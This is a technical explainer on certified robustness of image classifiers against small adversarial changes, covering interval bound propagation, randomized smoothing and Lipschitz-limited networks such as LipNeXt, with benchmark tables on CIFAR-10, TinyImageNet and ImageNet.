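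This gets worse with depth. Suppose one layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the next layer adds and subtracts those two results and halves them. The output is x1 and x2 again, but IBP has doubled the width of its intervals. After ten pairs of these layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

Theorists have studied the limits of this adaptation. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function there is a network that approximates it and whose IBP bounds come as close as desired to the function's true range. That network may be extremely large, though, and training may never find it. In 2021 the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness claim about those points that IBP cannot prove. They also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. Given any radius below 1, they could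 construct a set of points at least 2 apart that no such network can classify with IBP certificates at that radius, even though the balls around the points do not overlap.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In experiments by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), training with a relaxation strictly tighter than IBP produced networks with worse certified robustness. This is surprising because tighter bounds exaggerate the danger less and so should restrict the network less. Their paper, *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, proves that a strictly tighter relaxation could never lower certified accuracy if training always found the best possible weights.

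Jovanović and colleagues argue that tightness is only one of the properties that matter. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so the loss needs to change smoothly as the weights change. CROWN's lower line has a slope of either 0 or 1, depending on which side of zero holds more of the unit's interval. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump. They call the absence of such jumps continuity. They also consider sensitivity, how strongly the bound reacts to changes in the weights. IBP's bounds are loose, but they change continuously and are not very sensitive.

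The evidence for the paradox is mixed. Mao and colleagues tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP, a tighter hybrid of IBP and linear relaxation, with equal care. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, IBP did better, with 35.28% certified accuracy against 32.59%. CROWN-IBP did better by about one point at radius 2/255, and by more than two points on TinyImageNet. So tighter bounds are not always worse for training, but nobody has found a way to make them reliably better.

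Recent methods get better results by weakening the IBP part. SABR first runs an attack and then applies IBP only to a small box around the adversarial example it found. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. AD-CERT, the method of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images and adds a little IBP. In tests on TinyImageNet, the weight of the IBP part ranged from 0.05 to 0.0005. As the weight fell, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then the network suddenly became almost impossible to certify.

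The loss in these methods is no longer a proven bound. This does not affect the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

### How far the certificates reach in 2026

The table compares three ways of training the usual seven-layer convolutional network. For scale, GoogLeNet, which misclassified the panda as a gibbon in 2014, had 22 layers. The first two rows for each dataset and radius come from Mao and colleagues, who used a refined form of adversarial training and a modernised IBP. The AD-CERT rows come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

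| Images and l-infinity radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
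| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.79% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

These results are respectable at the smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, choosing AD-CERT over adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by ten points and accuracy under attack by four, but provides a proof of robustness for almost two-thirds of the images. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under attack falls by only two points.

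At 8/255, clean accuracy falls much further, by 25 points, and the network misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered pictures. A better verifier would hardly raise certified accuracy, which is already within one point of accuracy under attack. Even an adversarially trained network of this size stays correct on only 42% of the images at that radius, so there is not much robustness to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also lists a result of 40.39% for SortNet, a differently built network whose output cannot change faster than its input. At 2/255, SortNet does worse than the networks trained with AD-CERT.

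Careful tuning has since raised the record at the smallest radii. One of the networks in the 2026 competition has 66.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 83.54% clean accuracy, and a wider network reaches 28.35% on TinyImageNet. Ladner and colleagues also report that the verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on such networks, ran out of time on 2,994 of them, which took more than 830 hours of computing. The largest undecided share was for a wider CIFAR-10 network, with 60.28% certified accuracy and another 14.33% of the images undecided. Its true worst-case accuracy could be between 60% and almost 75%, so it may well be more robust than the record holder.

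Published records are also somewhat too high. Researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test images, which should be kept for the final measurement. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the resulting networks were always worse on the test set. They also found that older methods had looked weak mainly because nobody had tuned them properly. At 8/255, all the methods they compared perform about equally well, and plain IBP is still among the best choices for anyone who cares more about clean accuracy. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since IBP training began in 2018.

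## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a new classifier out of an existing one by adding random noise to the input many times and taking a vote among the resulting predictions. The proof concerns only the vote, so it avoids the layer-by-layer calculations of bound propagation. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first ImageNet classifier with robustness certificates, but their certified radii were smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the largest radius that can be proved from such a vote, and most later work builds on its theorem.

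### From votes to a radius

The existing network is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier gives the answer that the base classifier would give most often on many copies of the picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise. This noise adds an independent random number to every value in the picture, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The designer chooses σ and uses the same value for every picture.

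Nobody can compute the smoothed classifier's answer exactly, because the base classifier would have to process infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common answer, say "panda".
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for "panda".
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability of a "panda" vote. The standard statistical formula gives a bound that is too high at most once in a thousand times.
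4. If p is above 1/2, return "panda" with the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the normal distribution function. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The second step needs new copies because the winner of the first 100 votes may owe part of its lead to luck.

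Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "panda". The observed share is 0.99, and its lower bound is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. The smoothed classifier therefore answers "panda" for every picture within an l2 distance of 1.15 from the original, and the probability that this certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%. The base classifier may still misclassify some of those pictures, but "panda" remains its most likely answer when noise is added to them.

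This calculation assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. A more general formula uses the shares of the two leading classes, pA and pB:

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

It gives a larger radius when the remaining votes are scattered over many classes.

### The worst possible base classifier

If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the noisy copies are centred on the altered picture, and the base classifier may answer "panda" for fewer of them. The proof assumes only that the base classifier answers "panda" for at least a share p of the noisy copies of the original picture. From this, Cohen and colleagues work out how small the share could be for the altered picture.

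The worst case is a base classifier that labels a share p of the noisy pictures around the original centre "panda", but as few as possible around the new centre. It gives that label to the pictures that are least likely around the new centre relative to the original one. With Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a picture lies in the direction of the attacker's move. The worst-case classifier therefore labels everything "panda" up to a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and gives everything beyond it another label. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

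Only one dimension now matters. A share p of the copies has to fall short of the boundary, so the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture. As the attacker moves the centre towards it, the share of "panda" votes falls to

lowest possible share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − distance moved/σ)

In the example, the boundary is 1.15 away. After a move of 1.0, "panda" still has at least 61% of the votes. After a move of 1.15, its share may be as low as 50%, and any further move could change the answer.

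The base classifier could be the worst-case one, so the vote alone is never enough to certify a larger radius. If the base classifier has a flat boundary, the certified radius equals the distance to that boundary.

The argument doesn't depend on the internals of the base classifier, so the classifier can have any number of parameters and any kind of layer. Similarly, a cryptographic reduction works for any attacking program because the proof uses only how often the program succeeds.

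### What a certificate costs

A limited number of votes puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if the base classifier answered "panda" for every picture in the world, 100,000 unanimous votes could not prove that the probability of a "panda" vote is 1. A class with a probability of 0.99993 would also win all 100,000 votes once in a thousand times, so 0.99993 is the highest bound available. The radius is then 3.81σ. The formula gives these ceilings at an error rate of 0.001:

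| Unanimous votes | Lower bound p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Doubling the maximum certified radius from 3.81σ to 7.62σ would take more than 500 trillion votes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to collect 100,000 votes for an ImageNet image, so at that speed a single certificate would take about 19,000 years. The defender has to do this extra computation, whereas lengthening a cryptographic key mainly adds work for the attacker.

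Improving the error rate takes much less computation. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method without randomness, argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses even if it gives a false certificate in fewer than one case in a thousand, and that lowering the rate would take significantly more noisy copies. But in the panda example, an error rate of one in a billion would shorten the radius only from 1.15 to 1.13, with the same 100,000 copies. If the vote is unanimous, using less than five times as many copies could lower the error rate to 2^−48, the chance of finding a 128-bit key in 2^80 guesses, with no loss of radius. *LipNeXt*'s other complaint, that each picture takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network, is harder to answer.

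A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer runs. Cohen and colleagues classified each ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, with 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. The classifier abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close, and on 1% when they used 10,000 copies.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions. In the worst case above, "panda" keeps 61% of the votes after a move of 1.0, but 61 votes out of 100 are too few for a confident answer. The certificate rules out a wrong majority but not an abstention. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a defender could certify a smaller radius, inside which the leading class keeps a comfortable margin.

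### More noise, less accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, so adding more noise is the obvious way to enlarge it. But the noise is already far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 194, more than a hundred times the radius in the example.

Networks with ordinary training usually misclassify the noisy images that smoothing relies on. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder et al., 2026) reports that an ImageNet network with ordinary training classified only 0.4% of images correctly after smoothing at σ = 0.5, compared with 56.5% for a network trained on noisy images. The theorem holds for both networks, but it is of little use when the majority vote is wrong.

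*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) avoids special training by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model and then through an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Diffusion models are networks that learn to remove noise from images, and people mostly use them to generate images. The theorem applies unchanged because the two networks, which have 857 million parameters in total, together form a base classifier.

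The diffusion model removed all the noise in a single step. Image generators usually take many small steps, which produce sharper pictures, but Carlini and colleagues found that with many steps the model tended to add details that were not in the original. An advanced step-by-step procedure that added no randomness did better than the single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for every copy.

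Their results on ImageNet, with 10,000 copies per certificate, show how the amount of noise affects accuracy:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at l2 radius 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the certified radius has a maximum, which is 3.20σ with 10,000 copies. The network with σ = 0.25 therefore cannot certify any picture beyond a radius of 0.8, however robust it is. At σ = 1.0 the maximum is 3.2, but the network misclassifies 40% of the unaltered pictures.

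The best noise level σ also varies from picture to picture, but the theorem assumes that σ is constant. If a defender chose σ separately for each picture, an attacker might change a picture into one for which the defender would choose a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ only needs to be constant within the certified ball. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice is constant nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error rates add up. The method takes about 60% more computation. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy over earlier work by a relative 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

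### Shortcuts that break the proof

The theorem is about the share of all noisy copies that get a given label. Some systems discard the copies that the classifier is unsure about and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can produce false certificates. If a system discards nine copies in ten and "panda" wins 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labeled "panda".

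In the smallest counterexample from Khilji and colleagues, the input is a single number and the noise has σ = 1. The system keeps only the noisy copies below −1, which it labels A, and those above 1, which it labels B. For the input −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining copies are labeled A, and the usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also tested a filter that other researchers had released, and found that answers changed within the supposedly certified radii.

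The simplest fix is to include the discarded copies in the total. In the counterexample, A then has 18.4% of all the copies and B has 13.6%, and the formula for the two leading classes gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also proved that the original formula is safe if the filter keeps a convex set of copies. The set in the counterexample is not convex because it consists of two separate pieces.

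Lin and colleagues instead tried to save computation by running the network once and using a formula to approximate how its outputs would vary under noise. This reduces the time per ImageNet picture from about 123 seconds to 11, but the lower bound then applies to the approximation, not the real vote. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the real vote of a network with ordinary training was right for 8.4% of the pictures, while the approximation gave 81.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The approximation cannot be close to the vote if it is right almost ten times as often, so the theorem does not support these radii.

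### Results on ImageNet since 2019

The table shows certified accuracy at four l2 radii, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets. Each paper reports results at the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Noisy copies per certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy pictures (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 100,000 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
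| Diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) | 10,000 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| Diffusion denoising with a specially trained classifier (2025) | 10,000 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 56% (79%) | 40% (68%) |

The last row comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They searched for the noise on which the diffusion model's errors did the most harm, and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, compared with 1,000 for Carlini and colleagues, so each of their figures has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points.

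Progress since 2022 has been slower than these rows suggest. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2 for DensePure, another diffusion method from 2022. Both figures are slightly higher than those from 2025. In the paper's measurements, a certificate takes 36 minutes per picture with DensePure, 26 minutes with the method of Carlini and colleagues and 3 minutes with plain smoothing. The paper's own method is faster and reaches 45.7% and 31.1%, but it relies on an estimate, possibly too low, of how quickly the network's output can change.

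The 32.7% in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* is less than diffusion denoising achieved at radius 1.5 in 2022. The paper's comparisons also need caution, because they list the 2019 network with σ = 0.25 as having a certified accuracy of 0% at radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues measured 49%.

A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one value in the picture from 0 to 255, ten values by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A thousand values are less than 1% of the 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The change that turned the panda into a gibbon had an l2 length of roughly 1.5, so a certificate at that radius would have ruled it out. Larger changes soon exceed the radii that smoothing can certify. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each value by half the full range also covers less than 1% of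 the picture, but its l2 length is about 17.

### Many small changes

The l2 certificates promise much less against an attacker who changes every value slightly. Changing all d values of a picture by ε moves it an l2 distance of ε × √d, so

guaranteed l-infinity radius = l2 radius / √d

For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, √d is 388. An l2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of 1/388, or about 0.66/255, which is less than one intensity level in an 8-bit image.

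The conversion shrinks the radius far less for small pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the square root of that is about 55. After some extra training of their classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures at an l2 radius of 0.5, which implies an l-infinity radius of 2.3/255. That is about as good as the record for bound propagation at 2/255. The smoothed classifier is also 91.2% accurate on unaltered pictures, making about half as many mistakes on them as the record holder. However, it was built from a classifier trained on a much larger collection of pictures, and its certificates have a small chance of error.

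Certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would require an l2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. A network can reduce the noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging blocks of 16 by 16 would lower the noise's standard deviation to 0.2, but would leave an image of only 14 by 14 pixels.

Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise because of this averaging. If the same image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging 4 by 4 blocks makes up for four times as much noise, so the l2 radius can be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the l-infinity radius stays the same.

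Other kinds of noise offer little improvement. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise that changes each value independently according to the same symmetric distribution, and considers a base classifier that uses only the sum of all the values. As in the simple model of the panda, random changes largely cancel in the sum, while an attacker's add up. The noise typically shifts the sum by σ × √d, but raising every value by ε shifts it by ε × d. With σ = 0.5 on a 224 by 224 picture, the noise typically shifts the sum by 194 and raising every value by a single 8-bit step shifts it by 590, so the attacker can overturn a very large majority.

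A certificate based only on votes has to allow for this classifier. For the l-infinity distance, Kumar and colleagues proved that

largest certifiable radius ≤ σ/(2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

If "panda" has 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5 and a single rival has the rest, this upper limit is 2.3/255 for a 224 by 224 picture. Gaussian noise already certifies 0.76/255, so no other noise of this kind could certify a radius more than about three times as large. A tighter limit holds for distributions shaped roughly like the Gaussian when one class has nearly all the votes. Uniform noise between −b and b is much worse, because its largest certifiable radius is below 2b/d and so shrinks like 1/d instead of 1/√d.

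Two other groups extended the result in 2020. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that noise must grow with √d to protect every base classifier against l-infinity changes, and argued that it would eventually obscure the content of the picture. Greg Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for every certificate that uses only vote shares.

These limits might not apply to a method that uses more information about the base classifier. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues always gives the radius for a flat boundary, but the real boundary may curve around the picture. Suppose the base classifier answers "panda" inside a large ball centred on a 224 by 224 picture and something else outside it, and suppose "panda" again wins 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5. The certified l2 radius is 1.16, but an attacker would have to move the picture a distance of about 18 to change the majority.

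In 2022 Raphaël Ettedgui and colleagues proved that a defender can detect such curvature by repeating the vote with several kinds of noise. In theory, the resulting certificate can come as close as desired to the true radius, but this requires still more runs of the network. In 2025 Blaise Delattre and colleagues combined the vote with a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change, which rules out the abrupt boundary of the worst case. To use that limit in a proof, however, the defender again has to examine the inside of the network and establish the limit layer by layer.

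## Networks with a limited rate of change

A limit on how fast a network's output can change is enough to give a certificate. Take a network with a single score that answers "panda" when the score is positive. Its Lipschitz constant K is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input, measured here in l2 distance. If the score is m, an attacker has to move the picture by at least m/K to bring the score down to zero:

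certified radius = m / K

A score of 3 and a constant of 2 give a radius of 1.5. Randomized smoothing is a special case of this rule. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that Φ⁻¹ of the "panda" share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and dividing that value by 1/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' radius.

With many classes, K limits the l2 length of the change in the whole list of scores, and the formula becomes

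certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × K)

The √2 is there because an attacker can lower the leading score and raise the runner-up at the same time. Moving each by 1 narrows the gap by 2, but changes the list of scores by an l2 distance of only √2.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The first has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a certified radius of 0.24, so the gap between its top two scores is about 0.34. The second, an ordinary ResNet-56, has a gap of 10.2, which is thirty times as large. Yet an attacker can close that gap by changing the picture by only about 0.07, so the constant of ResNet-56 must be at least about 100. A large gap therefore can't be used to judge robustness unless the constant is known.

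Once K is known, each certificate takes a single run of the network, where smoothing needs thousands.

### Multiplying the layers

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of its layers takes much less computation and gives an upper bound. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch any change, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. If one layer can triple a change and the next can double it, the two together can make it at most six times as large.

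The product of the layers' constants is always a valid upper limit on the network's constant, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies x1 by 10 and divides x2 by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. With ten such pairs, the product is 10^20, while the true constant is still 1.

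Trained networks have the same problem. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a product of 998 for one network. A method that takes more computation lowered the limit to 407, while the fastest change measured on actual data was 28. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) estimates a constant of about 2,500 for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and nearly 10 trillion for GoogLeNet, the network from the panda example. With GoogLeNet's constant, a gap of 10 between the top two scores would certify a radius of less than a trillionth.

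Such a large limit on the rate of change doesn't show that GoogLeNet is fragile. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which first calculated these limits layer by layer, pointed out that a large limit doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

### Layers that preserve distance

The product is exact if no layer stretches or shrinks anything, as is the case with orthogonal matrices. They rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, so the distance between any two inputs stays the same. A stack of a hundred orthogonal layers still has a constant of exactly 1.

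This explains why Lipschitz limits can succeed where IBP fails. The pairs of layers that kept widening IBP's intervals by adding and subtracting x1 and x2 are orthogonal apart from a scaling factor, and the Lipschitz constants in each pair multiply to 1. The small network from the same section also has an orthogonal first layer, apart from a factor of √2. Its two linear layers each have a constant of √2, so K is 2. At the input (2, 1) the score is 1.5, so the certified l2 radius is 0.75, which is exactly the distance to the nearest input with a different answer.

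ReLUs erase negative values, which can make the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants larger than the constant of the whole network. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The absolute value has a constant of 1, but the two linear layers have a constant of √2 each, so their product is 2. In 2019 Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse replaced the ReLU with a step that sorts its inputs. The most common version, MaxMin, sorts them in pairs. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length, and a network with MaxMin can compute the absolute value with a product of 1.

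Keeping the layers orthogonal during training is harder. Early methods penalized departures from orthogonality, which brought the matrices close to orthogonal but gave no guarantee. Most later methods train unrestricted numbers and convert them into an orthogonal matrix at every step. This conversion takes a lot of computation and can introduce errors. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, note that one popular conversion cuts off an infinite series, which can leave a layer with a constant above 1 and invalidate the certificates. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonium*, report critical errors in existing implementations of such layers.

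### What a small constant costs

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 needs a gap of at least √2 between its top two scores to certify a radius of 1, and it cannot get one by scaling up its scores. It has to use features that differ between the classes by large distances in the picture itself. Lai and colleagues argue that these networks have too little capacity to achieve large gaps on all the training pictures. Their training method therefore stops rewarding increases in a picture's gap once it is large enough, which leaves more capacity for the other pictures.

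There is a harder limit for the l-infinity distance. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) considers inputs made of d values that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the network has to answer "yes" only if all d values are 1. Any two different inputs are an l-infinity distance of 1 apart, so a classifier could have a certified radius of 1/2 at every input.

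A single linear unit falls far short of this. If its l-infinity constant is 1, the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. With d inputs, at least one weight has an absolute value of at most 1/d, so changing that input from 1 to 0 moves the score by at most 1/d. But changing any one input from 1 to 0 must change the answer, so the score has to be positive before the change and negative after it. At least one of those two scores is therefore within 1/(2d) of zero.

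Zhang and colleagues proved that for every non-constant rule that depends only on how many of its d inputs are 1, there is a set of examples on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), however many layers it has. A standard network alternates linear layers with functions that act on each unit separately, such as ReLUs, and each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the limit is 1/1568 instead of 1/2.

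Sorting avoids this limit too. If each input is 0 or 1, a score equal to the smallest input minus 1/2 is 1/2 when all inputs are 1 and −1/2 otherwise. This score never changes by more than the largest change to any single input. SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues built from units that sort their inputs, has one of the better results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The theorem does not apply to the l2 distance. For that distance, according to Brau and colleagues, ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate every single-output function with the same constant if each layer adds its result to its input. Nobody knows whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

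### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind most recent progress in AI, use attention layers to combine information from different parts of the input. An attention layer calculates how much each part should influence another by multiplying their contents together. Multiplication can make it impossible to set a Lipschitz limit. For example, the function x² changes faster as x grows, so no single constant limits its rate of change for all values of x. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention also has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

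Modifying a transformer's attention and restricting its weights can limit its rate of change, but accuracy suffers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A model with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they allowed larger weights, their model matched the ordinary one's accuracy, but the proven limit on its constant rose to 10^264. The true constant is probably much smaller, since the largest value inside the model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160.

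In theory, a better compromise may exist. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) proved in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that a modified transformer with a limited rate of change can approximate any function that obeys the same limit, but the proof does not show how to train it. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image.

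### How LipNeXt works

*LipNeXt*, a January 2026 paper by Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, describes a network built mainly from orthogonal matrices and an operation that moves information across the image while preserving distances exactly. The network uses neither attention nor convolution.

Ordinary training adds a small correction to each weight, after which an orthogonal matrix is no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt's training multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. In two dimensions, a rotation by 30 degrees followed by one of half a degree is a rotation by 30.5 degrees, so the result is still orthogonal. In more dimensions, the small rotation is

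exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. The training program computes A from the gradient and makes each entry the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, which guarantees that exp(A) is a rotation. Calculating the whole series would be slow. But large networks learn in small steps, so A is usually small and two to four terms after I are enough. The small errors add up, and the program therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

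These matrices mix the features at one position in the picture, but the network must also compare neighbouring positions. LipNeXt shifts a sixteenth of the features one step in each of four directions (left, right, up and down) and leaves the other three-quarters in place. Values that leave the picture at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shifts only rearrange the values and preserve all distances. *LipNeXt* includes a proof that a filter applied to one feature at a time preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. *LipShiFT* (2025) had already used shifts in place of attention.

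The method is fast. On eight H100 graphics processors, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues, took 10.5 minutes with only 86 million parameters. Part of the speed comes from a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that the constant is then only as reliable as the arithmetic used throughout training.

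### Accuracy and size

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, according to *LipNeXt*. A few were much larger but gained little from their size. On TinyImageNet, at an l2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 23.2% for SLL with 1.1 billion parameters, 29.0% for BRONet with 75 million, and 35.0% for LipNeXt with 256 million.

These are the results on CIFAR-10, where some of the networks also trained on pictures from a diffusion model:

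| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified at l2 radius 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
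| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The larger LipNeXt network did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii when trained without the generated images, because it overfitted the small training set. Adding the images made the larger network better than the smaller one at every radius, though mostly in clean accuracy. The images helped more than the extra parameters did. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network at radius 108/255 by almost twelve points, and doubling the network's size then added less than one point.

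An l2 radius of 108/255 allows an attacker to change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1.95/255. The largest network's certified accuracy of 55.8% is therefore roughly comparable with the 66% that bound propagation certifies at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, and the network's clean accuracy is nine points higher.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet is an earlier design from the same group.

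| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean accuracy, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated pictures | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

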